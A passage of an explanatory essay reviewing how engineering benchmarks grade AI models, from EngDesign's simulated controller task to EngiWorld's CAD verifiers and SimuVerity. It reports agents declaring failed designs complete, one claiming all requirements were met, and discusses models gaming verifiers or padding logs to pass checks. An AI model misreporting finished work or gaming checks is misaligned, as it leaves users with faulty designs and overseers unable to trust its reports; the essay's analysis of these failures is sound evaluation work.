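Detailed information about a plant is often confidential, and its owner may not want it on another company's servers. Heesch and colleagues therefore relied mainly on models with about 70 billion parameters, which they could run on two workstations. They added GPT-4o to see how much better a cloud model would do. Using local models made the test more realistic for many manufacturers, but it meant three of the four models were well below the best of their time.

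The questions were evidently not too sensitive to share, since GPT-4o answered the same ones and they are now public. Confidentiality probably matters more for larger tasks, in which a model would need the plant's drawings, settings and fault records. Such tasks would be closer to an engineer's job, but outsiders could not check them or repeat the test.

All four models are now old. Heesch and colleagues recommend regular retesting, but no one seems to have published a rerun of their questions on newer models. Anyone who tries one will have to consider contamination, because the questions and marked answers have been online since 2025.

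A manufacturer that has to keep its data in-house can now run much better models, but they may still be inconsistent. Qwen3.8-27B is smaller than any of Heesch and colleagues' local models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, it solved 89% of the business tasks at least once but only 11% every time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger cloud model, solved 87% at least once and 22% every time, so moving to the cloud doesn't necessarily make results consistent.

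The closest later work is *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on sensor data from industrial robots. It also cites confidentiality as a reason such data is rare. The researchers recorded much of their own data, deliberately causing 27 kinds of fault. The questions ask what a robot is doing, how an event will affect it, what would have happened otherwise, and what an operator should do. Only the last kind needs a free-form answer, which three model judges score as 0, 0.5 or 1.

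Unlike Heesch and colleagues, the researchers gave a sample of 60 questions to a human expert. The expert scored 0.96 on reading the robot's state and 0.98 on predicting the effect of an event, against 0.71 and 0.66 for the best model. The expert scored only 0.63 on questions about what would have happened otherwise, and didn't beat the best model. Without the expert's result, low scores on those questions would have looked like a weakness specific to the models.

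*FactoryBench* also provides some evidence on whether scores on easily checked questions predict how well models make practical decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on all three kinds of structured question but came fourth of six on the free-form decisions, scoring 15.9% against 21.5% for GPT-5.1, which came first. Both scores are low, but the decisions often depended on knowing a particular manufacturer's recovery procedure, which an operator could look up in the manual.

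The errors resemble those that Heesch and colleagues saw in older models. When nothing was wrong with the robot, GPT-5.1 gave that answer only 14% of the time. When a single setting was wrong, it typically listed 8 to 12 general suggestions for tuning the robot. It named the exact correction in one of 143 cases, and the other five models never did.

Turning everyday industrial work into test questions can also bring a benchmark back towards the exam format. *IndustryBench* (2026) has 2,049 questions about buying industrial products, based on Chinese national standards and product records. The best of 17 models scored 2.08 out of 3 after deductions for answers that contradicted a safety requirement. But many of the reference answers are a few words long, such as the right kind of hose for a vacuum cleaner in an explosive environment. The researchers also tried using real conversations between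 buyers and sellers, but dropped them because the questions often depended on details of the deal missing from the extracted text, and because many of the claims couldn't be verified.

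## Grading designs by running them in a simulator

IndustryBench is limited to short answers partly because longer ones couldn't be verified. Some design tasks avoid that problem because a computer can calculate how a design would behave. For the kitchen job, a short program can calculate how far any beam the model proposes would sag and compare the result with the 25 mm limit, whereas an answer key would have to list every acceptable combination of beam, post and steel section. A program that decides whether a submitted solution meets the requirements is called a verifier. Engineers already have simulators for circuits, structures and aircraft that can do most of the calculation.

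Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, built a benchmark called EngDesign on this idea.

### One controller from specification to score

One EngDesign task involves a stirred tank in a chemical plant. Steam heats the tank, and a controller has to hold the temperature steady by opening and closing the steam valve. The model has to describe how the tank responds and then design the controller.

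The task description gives a measured response to a sudden change in the steam supply. The temperature covers 28.3% of its eventual change after 23 seconds and 63.2% after 36 seconds. The model has to fit these figures to a formula with a delay *θ*, during which nothing happens, and a time constant *τ*, which sets how quickly the temperature then changes:

*y*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−(*t* − *θ*)/*τ*)

This formula reaches 28.3% at *θ* + *τ*/3 and 63.2% at *θ* + *τ*. The 13 seconds between the two readings are therefore two thirds of *τ*, which makes *τ* 19.5 seconds and *θ* 16.5 seconds, and the problem up to this point could be an exam question.

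The controller has no single right answer. It has to meet four requirements:

- **Gain margin of at least 7 dB:** the controller could react about 2.2 times as strongly before the temperature began to swing out of control.
- **Phase margin of at least 60°:** this angle measures how much extra delay the system could tolerate.
- **Overshoot of at most 10%:** when the operator sets a new temperature, the tank may go past it by no more than a tenth of the change.
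- **Settling time of at most 150 seconds:** the temperature has to stay close to the new setting from then on.

A common choice is a PI controller, which reacts both to the present error and to the error that has built up over time. If its integral time, which sets the balance between the two, equals *τ*, the margins depend only on the controller's strength *K*:

gain margin = π*τ*/(2*θK*)

phase margin = 90° − (*θK*/*τ*) × 180°/π

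The model submits its reasoning as text and its design in separate fields, which hold *θ*, *τ* and the coefficients of the controller's formula. For *K* = 0.5, the coefficients are 9.75 and 0.5 in the numerator and 19.5 and 0 in the denominator. The grading software reads these fields, simulates the controller and measures the result. Calculating the response for two values of *K* shows what it would find:

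| | Required | *K* = 0.5 | *K* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain margin | at least 7 dB | 11.4 dB | 7.3 dB |
| Phase margin | at least 60° | 66° | 51° |
| Overshoot | at most 10% | under 1% | 18% |
| Settling time | at most 150 s | 80 s | 123 s |
| Rise time (from 10% to 90%) | none | 42 s | 20 s |

The design passes with *K* = 0.5. Raising *K* to 0.8 makes the tank heat up twice as fast, but the design then breaks two requirements and fails. It still earns partial credit, because each EngDesign task has a rubric that divides 100 points among several items. If the tank model and the four requirements were worth 20 points each, this design would score 60. A controller with a different formula would go through the same simulation, and its score would not depend on whether anyone had thought of it before.

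### The rest of EngDesign

EngDesign has 101 tasks, with 473 graded items, in nine fields: control, robotics, signal processing, structures, mechanical systems, digital hardware, analogue circuits, computer architecture and operating systems. More than 40 contributors proposed 186 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini checked whether each description contained enough information, and contributors filled the gaps it found. Reviewers then went through the description, rubric and grading code with the contributor, and faculty experts in the field reviewed each task again. These checks eliminated 85 proposals.

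Each remaining task has a reference design that meets all the requirements, which proves that the task is possible. The model doesn't have to match this design.

The checks make the grading fairer, but they should also leave no information missing, unlike in the kitchen job. If a contributor had forgotten to say how the tank responds, the reviewers would have asked for the figures.

Some of the tasks are also calculations rather than designs, such as finding a racing car's fastest lap or the load on the driver's neck in a corner. One structural task is to find the best layout of material in a cracked plate, using no more than a quarter of the available area. But the answer has fields only for the highest stress, the share of material and whether the layout is symmetrical. Because the model never submits the layout itself, the grading software can't simulate it and can only check the reported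 values.

### A third of the tasks at best

Guo and colleagues tested 12 models or settings, with three attempts at each task. Models answered in one go, without seeing any simulation results. Five of the results were:

| Model | Pass rate | Average score out of 100 | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4% | 49.0 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 34.0% | 49.9 | 0.57 |
| o1 | 29.2% | 48.5 | 0.62 |
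| DeepSeek-V3 (text-only tasks) | 17.9% | 36.0 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2% | 33.6 | 0.20 |

The top two pass rates are too close to show which model is better. Partial credit makes the models look more alike than the pass rates do. DeepSeek-V3 passed about half as many tasks as o3 but earned nearly three quarters as many points. Partial credit is useful for measuring progress, but a controller that meets three out of four requirements still can't be installed in a plant.

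The robustness ratio measures consistency. It is the number of tasks a model passed on all three attempts, divided by the number it passed at least once:

*R* = *N*(all)/*N*(any)

If a model passes ten tasks at least once and six of them every time, *R* is 0.6. If a model had the same chance *p* of passing each task it can do, *R* would be *p*³/(1 − (1 − *p*)³), so a ratio of 0.61 would correspond to a *p* of about 0.85. The ratio doesn't measure how much a model can do, since a model that passed one task three times and failed everything else would score 1.

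Results varied widely by field. With high reasoning effort, o3 passed 69% of its robotics attempts, while no model passed any attempt at an analogue circuit. There are only five analogue tasks, but they are demanding. One is to design a complete amplifier of about 20 transistors that meets six requirements at once. In the example Guo and colleagues print, o4-mini submitted a circuit with eight transistors.

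The same answer shows how formatting can affect a simulated test. o4-mini wrote in its reasoning that a certain line must not begin with a dot, and then began the line with a dot. In another of the analogue tasks, that mistake alone automatically scores zero. The eight-transistor circuit would have failed anyway, but a pass rate of zero doesn't show how many answers failed because of the circuit design and how many because of formatting. Models earned partial credit in this field, up to 31 points out of 100 on average.

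The benchmark also has no human score. A reference design shows that someone could solve the task, perhaps over several days with a simulator, but not how often an engineer would succeed in a single attempt without a simulator.

### Missing knowledge and broken constraints

To find out why designs failed, Guo and colleagues examined the failures of three models by hand and gave each failure one or more labels:

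- **Domain knowledge error:** the model lacks engineering knowledge that the task needs.
- **Constraint violation:** the design breaks a stated limit.
- **Overreliance on prior knowledge:** the model applies a textbook solution without adapting it.
- **Hallucination:** the model makes something up, such as a result it never calculated.
- **Computation error:** the method is right but the arithmetic is wrong.

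Missing knowledge and broken constraints made up about 55% to 67% of the error labels, and computation errors at most 9%. In one robotics task, o4-mini had to use a particular search algorithm to find a path around obstacles. Instead, it ignored the obstacles, correctly calculated the straight-line distance, and reported 49.96 m with an estimated error of 0.05 m.

Each percentage is a share of the error labels, and a failed design can have several labels. On the project's website, Guo and colleagues count 111 labels for 70 failed tasks by o4-mini. If 9% of those labels were computation errors, about one failed task in seven (14%) contained a computation error.

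I would also treat the categories with some caution, because two of the published examples don't hold up. In a control task, o4-mini divided the top and bottom of its controller's formula by 3.3166. The published analysis labels this a domain knowledge error that changed the controller's strength, but dividing both parts of a fraction by the same number doesn't change its value. A simulator would treat the two versions as identical, whereas a script that compared coefficients with a reference would mark the answer wrong.

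The other example is a small electric robot that has to reach 3 m/s, climb a 10° slope and run for half an hour. o4-mini chose a 15 kg robot with 15 cm wheels and a gear ratio of 8. According to the analysis, mistakes in the reasoning led to a design that doesn't meet all the requirements. But with the figures in the task description, the robot needs 2.08 N·m of torque at the wheels to climb the slope, and the motor and gears supply 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 N·m. The speed and battery life are sufficient too. The design would fail if the grading code multiplied the torque by the motor's 80% efficiency, leaving 1.92 N·m, but the description doesn't ask for that. The two published examples show that a simulated result depends on assumptions in the grading code, which the model can't see, but they are too few to show how common such problems are.

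### Trying again with the simulator's results

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues let four models revise their designs. After each attempt, the model received its previous answers and the scores, measurements and diagnostic logs from the grading software. In the tank example, a model told that its overshoot was 18% could reduce *K*. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 passed almost 60% after ten rounds, but no model passed the analogue circuit tasks.

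Some of this improvement probably came from having more attempts, not from the feedback. In the main test, o3 passed 34.4% of single attempts and had a robustness ratio of 0.61. Together, these figures imply that it passed between about 40% and 46% of the tasks at least once in three attempts without feedback. Ten attempts would presumably have raised that share further. The experiment had no group that got ten attempts without feedback, so it can't separate the two effects.

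Whether one attempt or ten is closer to engineering practice depends on where the feedback comes from. Few engineers would size a 20-transistor amplifier and send it for manufacture without simulating it. An engineer who found that the kitchen beam sagged by 39 mm would try another section. A test that allows only one attempt and no simulator, like an exam taken without tools, may therefore understate how useful a model would be at work.

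In EngDesign, the program that gives the model feedback also decides whether its design passes. A model could therefore adjust a number until the design passes without understanding why the earlier ones failed. An engineer can run any number of simulations before building, but can't build ten ceilings to find one that doesn't sag. A closer imitation of practice would let the model use a simulator freely, then judge its final design once under conditions it hadn't seen. Testing on hidden cases is a separate method with its own problems.

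The number of rounds also affects how much time and money a design takes. Ten quick simulations of a tank use very little of either, but if each attempt needs a day of computing or a physical prototype, a model that gets the design right in two rounds is much more useful than one that needs ten.

### Improving a design that already works

*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests how well models improve a design over repeated attempts. Its 47 tasks include lightening a steel tower, charging a battery quickly, designing optical components and speeding up encryption software. In each task, the model starts with a working but mediocre design and has a fixed number of attempts.

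For each attempt, a verifier returns two results. One is *v*, which is 1 if the design satisfies all the hard constraints and 0 if it doesn't. The other is a score *s*, which counts only when *v* is 1. The final result after *B* attempts is the best score among the valid designs:

*s*\* = max *s*ₜ, over all attempts *t* ≤ *B* with *v*ₜ = 1

In the battery task, for instance, a charging plan must stay within limits on voltage, temperature and damage to the cell. Among plans that meet these limits, those that charge the cell faster and more gently score higher. A continuous score suits this task better than a pass mark because there may be no best possible plan, and a better one is always useful.

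Chi and colleagues gave nine models 100 attempts each, using the same search software. They ranked the models on each task and averaged the ranks, because scores for steel towers and encryption speeds have different units. GPT-5.4 came first with an average rank of 3.54, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63 and GLM-5 with 4.34.

The order at the top is very uncertain. GPT-5.4's first run gave it an average rank of 5.68, in the lower part of the table. The researchers then reran it on all 47 tasks and used the new results, but kept the original results for the other models. If a rerun can move a model by two places, a lead of 0.09 is too small to show which model is better.

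The average also hides large differences between tasks. GPT-5.4 had or tied for the best score on 24 of the 47 tasks, but it came last on all three structural ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which was second overall, came first on both tasks that involved making a steel structure lighter, so a firm that designs towers has reason to try it.

In a longer run of 500 attempts with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the chance that attempt *t* would set a new record fell roughly as 1/*t*, so a model would make about as many improvements between attempts 5 and 50 as between 50 and 500. The size of the *k*-th improvement fell roughly as 1/*k*. After 50 to 100 attempts, there was usually little left to gain.

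Chi and colleagues also tested whether to keep revising one design or start again several times. With at most 256 attempts in total, one long series did best. Two or four shorter series reached 99% of its score, eight reached 97%, and 16 series of 16 attempts reached 91%. They conclude that the length of each series matters more than the number of series, but a few restarts made little difference, and the comparison covers only ten tasks and one model.

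### The models that have taken these tests

The published results on both benchmarks predate the models of late 2026. The leaderboard on Guo and colleagues' website dates from June 2025, and the newest models named on the page for Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (2026) are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. o3's pass rate of 34% in one attempt is therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do with a simulator.

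Frontier-Eng provides a small piece of newer evidence on EngDesign, because it combines seven EngDesign problems into a single task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Seed 2.0 Pro tied for the best score on that task. They may have tied because they all got full marks, though the published ranks don't show this. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two best models overall, came eighth and ninth.

### What a simulation leaves out

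A simulator can check only the requirements that someone has written down. In the tank task's description, the controller has to respond well to disturbances as well as to new settings. But the overshoot and settling time requirements apply only to a new setting, and nothing directly measures how the tank recovers if, say, cold liquid flows in. Another EngDesign task is to find how thick a steel beam must be to bend by less than 1 mm. The appendix's summary of that task includes no limit on weight or cost, so a beam a metre thick would presumably pass.

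When there are competing goals, someone also has to decide how much each is worth. A Frontier-Eng task asks for a control policy for a data centre, and scores each of four scenarios as

100 × √(0.85*C* + 0.15*W*) − 5*D* − 0.5*L*

where *C* and *W* are the fractions of carbon emissions and water saved, *D* is the number of computing jobs dropped and *L* is the number finished late. A policy that saves 20% of the carbon and 10% of the water scores 43 points. If it could save another 5.4 percentage points of carbon by dropping one job, the score would stay the same. The researchers have therefore already decided what a dropped job is worth, which in the kitchen would be like telling the engineer how many pounds the couple would pay to avoid a post. The model still has to find a good compromise, but it doesn't have to find out what the client wants.

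Simulators also simplify the physics, and an optimiser may exploit whatever they leave out. Suppose a simulator checks the stress in a steel frame but not whether its bars will buckle. A model that removes as much steel as the simulator allows will tend to produce long, thin bars, which are the most likely to buckle. This can happen without any attempt to cheat, because the design with the best score has that flaw.

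Frontier-Eng has two battery-charging tasks, one of which uses a more detailed simulation. The nine models' ranks on the two tasks have a correlation of only 0.1, using the same rank correlation formula as for the house renovations earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with the simpler simulation and last with the more detailed one. The simulators may not be the main cause of this disagreement, because the scoring rules also differ and small differences in score can produce large differences in rank. Even so, neither task alone is a sound basis for choosing a model for battery design.

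Chi and colleagues took precautions against deliberate cheating. Models can't change the verifier or the reference data, their designs run in a separate temporary folder, and the scores come from the verifier's own records. Some tasks also use random inputs. These measures stop a model from reporting a false score, but not from fitting its design too closely to a fixed simulation. The data centre task, for example, always uses the same four scenarios, so a policy could do well on those weeks of weather and badly on others.

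Access to software is also a problem. In the paper, 34 of the 101 EngDesign tasks need specialised programs such as MATLAB or Cadence, which is used for circuit design, while the website gives the number as 48. A team without these programs can still use the open tasks, but these include only 7 of the 18 control tasks and none on analogue circuits, the field in which models did worst. The models also rank differently on the open tasks, where o4-mini with high reasoning effort comes first with 40.5% and o3 gets 35.9%.

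Few of the tasks, if any, come from production engineering work, although Guo and colleagues describe every one as a real-world design problem. The sources in their appendix are mostly educational. It cites course material from the University of Illinois, where most of the researchers work, for at least a dozen tasks, and all five analogue circuit tasks come from projects in a single course there. For another 18 tasks, including the stirred tank, it cites MATLAB's published examples.

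Course projects can still be good tests of design, and students often find them much harder than exams. But they have a known solution and a manageable size, and a model may have seen similar solutions during training. That risk has grown since EngDesign came out, because AI4Manufacturing now offers a copy of the benchmark on the sharing site Hugging Face, in a format meant for training language models. Access requires approval, and there is no evidence that any developer has used it, but anyone who tests a new model on EngDesign will now have to ask whether the model was trained on that copy.

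## Checking the files an agent makes in engineering software

In EngDesign's cracked-plate task, the model output a stress value without the layout it came from, so the grading software had nothing to simulate. A verifier can check much more if it has the artefact, the file an engineer would hand over, such as a 3D model, a circuit layout or a drawing. A model usually makes this file by working as an agent, operating engineering programs over many steps.

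### A plate that one bolt doesn't fit

Suppose the kitchen beam needs a steel end plate 160 mm long, 100 mm wide and 10 mm thick, with four 18 mm bolt holes. In the agent's 3D model, one hole stops 1 mm short of the far side. The plate looks correct from the front, but a plate made from the file would take only three bolts.

Comparing overall shapes would hardly reveal the fault. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together, which is 1 for identical shapes. The correct plate has a volume of 149,821 mm³, and the faulty one has an extra 254 mm³ of steel in the hole, so the IoU is 149,821/150,076, or 0.998. Checking that the hole is empty would find the fault.

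Other faults appear only when someone uses the file. If the builder switches to larger bolts, an engineer expects to enlarge all four holes by changing one number. *CADEngBench* (2026) requires a CAD model to respond predictably to such changes and to connect to other parts through valid joints. *CAD-bench* includes threaded parts that must fit together and gear trains that must work.

### How a verifier measures a file

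*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest test of this kind. It has 1,301 tasks in 26 engineering applications, covering mechanical parts, physical simulation, machining, buildings, electronics and 3D graphics. Experts collected the tasks from sources such as user guides, forums and textbooks. In about half the tasks, the agent types commands and scripts, and in the rest it works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard.

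When the agent stops, a verifier reopens its files, either in the original application or with a program that reads the format. Depending on the task, it checks:

- **Geometry:** the outline at a given cross-section may have to match within 0.005 to 0.08 mm, and a hole may contain at most 0.1 mm³ of leftover material. The end plate's blocked hole contains 254 mm³.
- **Connections:** every pin in a circuit has to connect to the right wire, with no tolerance.
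- **Physical behaviour:** results such as stresses have to fall within a permitted error, and the simulation has to use the required materials and loads.

The verifier also re-imports files in exchange formats, so it fails a design that the agent damaged during export. This is fair, since a colleague would receive the damaged file.

### Three trials for the verifier itself

A verifier can reject a good design or accept a bad one. Gao and colleagues tested for both errors with reference solutions, other valid solutions and deliberately flawed submissions:

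| Submissions | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 96 | 96 |
| Other valid solutions | 85 | 85 |
| Flawed submissions | 42 | 0 |

The perfect results are limited evidence because half of the flawed submissions were empty and the other half were reports that gave figures without any design files. An agent evidently can't pass by handing in nothing, but the trial doesn't show how often a verifier would accept a plausible design with a small fault, like the end plate. A harder trial would make one hole in a correct design slightly too narrow or too shallow and check whether the verifier rejected it.

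The other two trials have limits too. All 96 reference solutions passed only after review and repair, and the researchers don't report how many failed at first. The alternative valid solutions came from only two kinds of task, so verifiers for other tasks might still reject an unusual but sound design.

### Feasibility first, then quality

Most EngiWorld tasks are pass or fail, and an agent passes only if it meets every requirement. Design optimisation tasks have a continuous score, which, as in Frontier-Eng, counts only if the design meets every constraint. When the goal is to improve on a starting design, a feasible design scores

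*q* = (*m* − *m*(start))/(*m*(reference) − *m*(start))

where *m* is the quantity to improve, and the verifier limits *q* to between 0 and 1. Suppose a bracket starts at 2.0 kg and the reference solution weighs 1.5 kg:

| Bracket | Mass | Within the stress limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 kg | yes | (1.6 − 2.0)/(1.5 − 2.0) = 0.8 |
| B | 1.4 kg | yes | 1.0 |
| C | 1.2 kg | no | 0 |

Bracket C scores zero even though it is the lightest. EngDesign would have given it partial credit for the requirements it met. In the actual results, 169 of 231 optimisation runs scored zero, mostly because the design was infeasible.

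Some tasks use another formula, 1 minus a weighted cost, under which even the starting design earns points. In one surface-modelling task, the surface the agents received already scored 0.880. GPT-5.6 Sol improved it slightly, to 0.892. Gemini 3.7 Flash made it worse and still earned 0.804, so it would apparently have done better by returning the original. On a circuit board layout, by contrast, Gemini raised the score from 0.647 to 0.982. A score on these tasks therefore means little without the starting score.

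### What seven models delivered

Gao and colleagues ran seven models on a sample of 306 tasks. Claude Opus 5 came first with 44.7 points out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. The other five scored between 16.7 and 26.3.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given application | 175 | 50.3 | 44.6 |
| Choosing a suitable application | 28 | 25.0 | 17.9 |
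| Building a model from drawings | 36 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Optimising a design | 33 | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| Several applications in a set order | 24 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Any route to the result | 10 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

Agents score higher when working from drawings than from text, but the drawing tasks use applications that they handle well. When agents had to read drawings, they scored 68% of what they scored on ordinary tasks in the same application. That figure fell to 30% when they had to choose the software and 11% when they had to coordinate several applications. Across all seven models, only 6 of 168 runs with several applications succeeded.

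The overall scores also don't show the large difference between typing commands and using a mouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 with commands, almost the same as Claude Opus 5 at 48.6, and cost $0.54 per task instead of $8.96. It scored 2.0 with screenshots and a mouse. A firm could save a lot of money with DeepSeek if its software accepts scripts, but would get almost nothing from it if the software depends on menus and buttons.

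### The same design by two routes

In ten of the tasks that use several applications, the agent designs a housing or mount for a circuit board, using four programs in a fixed order. KiCad supplies the board's dimensions, OpenSCAD builds the enclosure, FreeCAD assembles the parts and checks the clearances, and Blender renders a picture. The agent must deliver 18 files, including intermediate files, reports and a log of the programs it ran.

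Each of these tasks has a second version with the same engineering target. The agent gets a computer without engineering software, installs whatever it likes, and delivers a single file containing the finished 3D assembly. The main evaluation tested seven models on both versions of four targets. All 28 runs failed with the prescribed programs and files, but 13 of 28 succeeded when the agents chose their own method. Six models met one target, four met another, three met a third, and none met the fourth.

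Gao and colleagues conclude that the handoffs between applications are the main obstacle. Their comparison can't quite establish this, because the free version removes the fixed order, the required software and 17 of the 18 files all at once. In one run, Gemini 3.7 Flash submitted a program log of 478 bytes when the minimum was 500, and failed before the verifier checked any geometry. On the free version of the same task, it built a valid assembly in 41 turns. In another run, an agent delivered all 18 files but used the wrong column name in the table of board dimensions, so the verifier couldn't find the diameter of a mounting hole and stopped. Both runs scored zero, but the scores don't show whether the housing would have fitted the board.

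There are good reasons to test the workflow as well as the result. If someone later moves a mounting hole, a colleague will need the table of dimensions to update the housing, and a wrong column name can stop the next program from reading the table. An employer may also allow only certain software. The minimum log size is harder to defend because it is a crude substitute for checking that the log is complete, and an agent could meet it by adding 22 meaningless characters.

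In another case, the task required an agent to apply a load as a force or a displacement, but the agent applied a pressure of 11.111 MPa to a 30 by 3 mm end face. That pressure amounts to 1,000 N, so the physical load was about right, but the agent had ignored an explicit instruction. Whether this should count as a failure depends on what the next person needs to do with the file.

The 6 successes in 168 runs therefore measure how often agents met every requirement of a prescribed process, and the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of requirements. The 13 in 28 measure how often they produced a valid design. The first figure matters more to a manufacturer with fixed procedures, and the second to a customer who only wants a housing. A benchmark could report both if its verifiers still checked the geometry after finding a fault in the paperwork.

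### When the agent reports that it has finished

An EngiWorld agent can end a run by declaring either completion or failure. In the 1,506 failed runs analysed, agents declared the work complete in 712 (47%), reached the turn limit in 706, and declared failure in only 48.

These are shares of the failures, whereas someone who receives a finished design wants to know how often "finished" is wrong. The last column below estimates this by assuming that every run that earned points also ended with a declaration of completion:

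| Model | Failed runs | Of these, declared complete | Wrong share of all such declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 186 | 162 (87%) | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 167 | 124 (74%) | about 47% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 224 | 90 (40%) | about 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 221 | 55 (25%) | about 39% |

By the estimate, the two models' declarations were wrong about equally often. The 87% makes GPT-5.6 Sol look far less trustworthy than Gemini in large part because Gemini more often ran out of turns. On tasks this hard, anyone who relied on an agent's declaration alone would receive a faulty design roughly half the time.

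An agent that makes a wrong declaration may have missed the fault rather than lied about it. GPT-5.6 Sol left 3.7 mm³ of material in one hole of a camera mount, about the volume of a cube 1.5 mm on each side. In another run, an agent gave a mounting hole a role that contradicted the circuit board, and stated in its final report that it had met all the requirements.

Letting agents look at pictures of their own work didn't reliably raise their scores. On 60 tasks without a reference drawing, access to an image viewer raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 33.3 to 36.6 but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 48.1 to 41.5 and Kimi K3's from 31.5 to 26.5. Some of these changes may be due to chance. An agent can't confirm from a picture that a hole has exactly the right depth, but one that can run scripts could measure the depth, as the verifier does.

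### BenchCAD and the speed of progress

The models in EngiWorld's results came out in mid-2026, and newer ones may do considerably better. BenchCAD's short history gives an idea of how quickly such scores can change. The first version of *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came out in May and has 17,900 parts from 106 families, such as gears, springs and drill bits. In its main task, the model sees four views of a part and writes a program that builds it. The grader runs the program and compares the resulting solid with the original by IoU, using a grid of 64 cells in each direction.

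On such a grid, the cells for a 160 mm end plate would be about 2.5 mm wide, so the 1 mm of steel blocking the hole might not register. Zhang and colleagues warn that a single shape score can overestimate ability, because a part may pass "the eye" but fail "the caliper". They therefore also measured whether programs used the operations that a part needs, such as sweeping a profile along a spiral to make a spring. On their leaderboard, the specialist model CADEvolve v3 had an IoU of 0.75 but used only 37% of the essential operations. OpenAI's o3 had an IoU of 0.50, well above the other general models, but only 5.6% of its programs ran. Its IoU presumably covers only those programs, so it is a poor guide to how often o3 would deliver a usable part.

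The best of the other general models had an IoU of only about 0.28 in May. *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.9% by September, and that the top scores eight months earlier were around 20%.

Training on similar parts can account for large gains on this test. When the researchers trained a small open model on BenchCAD's own data, its IoU rose from almost zero to 0.75, above every general model they had tested. The data is public, so other developers could do the same, though this is not evidence that OpenAI did. The BenchCAD project has since announced plans for a harder edition with private test parts. Its maintainers recalculate every leaderboard score from the models' raw answers, and version 1.0 uses no language model as a judge.

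BenchCAD 2.0 followed on 12 October, according to *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026), a paper on a separate CAD benchmark. The new BenchCAD tests agents that can use tools, see what their programs produce and revise their work. Version 2.1 has 100 core cases in six kinds of task, including rebuilding parts and assemblies from drawings and wiring circuit boards. In November, Stevenson (2026) reported in *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 with tools, compared with 0.444 for Fable 5.1 in the same configuration. This 39-point gain is too large to be luck, even with only 100 cases.

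Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and 0.754 in BenchCAD's standard harness. A harness is the software that gives a model instructions and tools. BenchCAD advises against comparing scores across harnesses, or between versions 2.0 and 2.1, so the fall from 95.9% on the first version to 83.5% on version 2.1 does not show that models got worse. The reliable comparison is the rise from 0.444 to 0.835.

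Building a design is a more demanding check than reopening its file. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that Claude designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and that the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. About a year earlier, the models Anthropic tried could not reliably lay out a circuit board. Three projects chosen by the company can't establish a success rate, but they show that recent gains in CAD scores have been accompanied by gains in designing hardware that works.

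### When the file is itself a simulation

A simulation model can run without errors and still be wrong. For example, a model of the stirred tank from EngDesign might produce a smooth temperature curve even if its steam valve had no effect on the tank. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for such faults with 101 tasks in Simulink, a program in which engineers build models of machines and control systems by connecting blocks. The tasks come from ten fields, including robotics, batteries and aerospace.

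Before a generated model is scored, the agent must deliver the file, Simulink must be able to run it, and the model must contain the required parts and connections and produce usable results. Models that meet these requirements then run through scenarios that include changing loads, faults and recovery. Each model receives scores from 0 to 100 on up to six criteria, depending on the task: accuracy, output quality, faithful mechanisms, correct control and causes, robustness across operating conditions, and response to changes.

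The final score multiplies the separate scores together, each raised to the power of its weight:

*S* = *v*₁^*w*₁ × *v*₂^*w*₂ × … × *v*₆^*w*₆

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, five scores of 90 and one of 10 give 62, whereas the ordinary average would be 77. A model that handles normal operation well but can't recover from a fault therefore loses more than it would under simple averaging.

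The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code, scored 42.86. It delivered a file in 95% of its runs, the file ran in 86%, and the model passed the third gate in 77%. Counting only successful simulations would have about doubled its score. The reference models averaged 96, though they had an advantage because experts derived the specifications and tests from those models' behaviour.

Resemblance to a reference was a poor substitute for running the tests, because grading by similarity would have penalised some of the best work. Experts sorted 95 engineering models that Opus 4.8 built by how closely their structure matched the reference. Seven of the 39 close matches scored zero, while half of the 24 best models were only partly similar or had a distinctly different structure. Among models that passed all three gates, those with a distinctly different structure averaged 61 and the close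 matches averaged 60.

The scores also agreed well with engineering judgement. Two experts rated 30 of Opus 4.8's models without seeing the scores, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark scores. Twelve of the 30 had scored zero, which makes agreement easier, but the correlation was still 0.88 for the other 18. All 30 came from one agent, so this doesn't show whether the scores are equally fair to different agents.

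The automatic scores don't measure whether another engineer can read the model. Of the 31 models Opus 4.8 built that had engineering scores of at least 70, experts judged 8 to have severely disordered layouts. Such a model may simulate a battery correctly, but a colleague who later has to change the battery will struggle to find the right block.

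## Grading a whole project with mandatory safety checks

The kitchen job would come with a folder of photographs, emails from the couple, a builder's quote and perhaps two floor plans, one of them out of date. The engineer has to decide which documents to trust before calculating anything.

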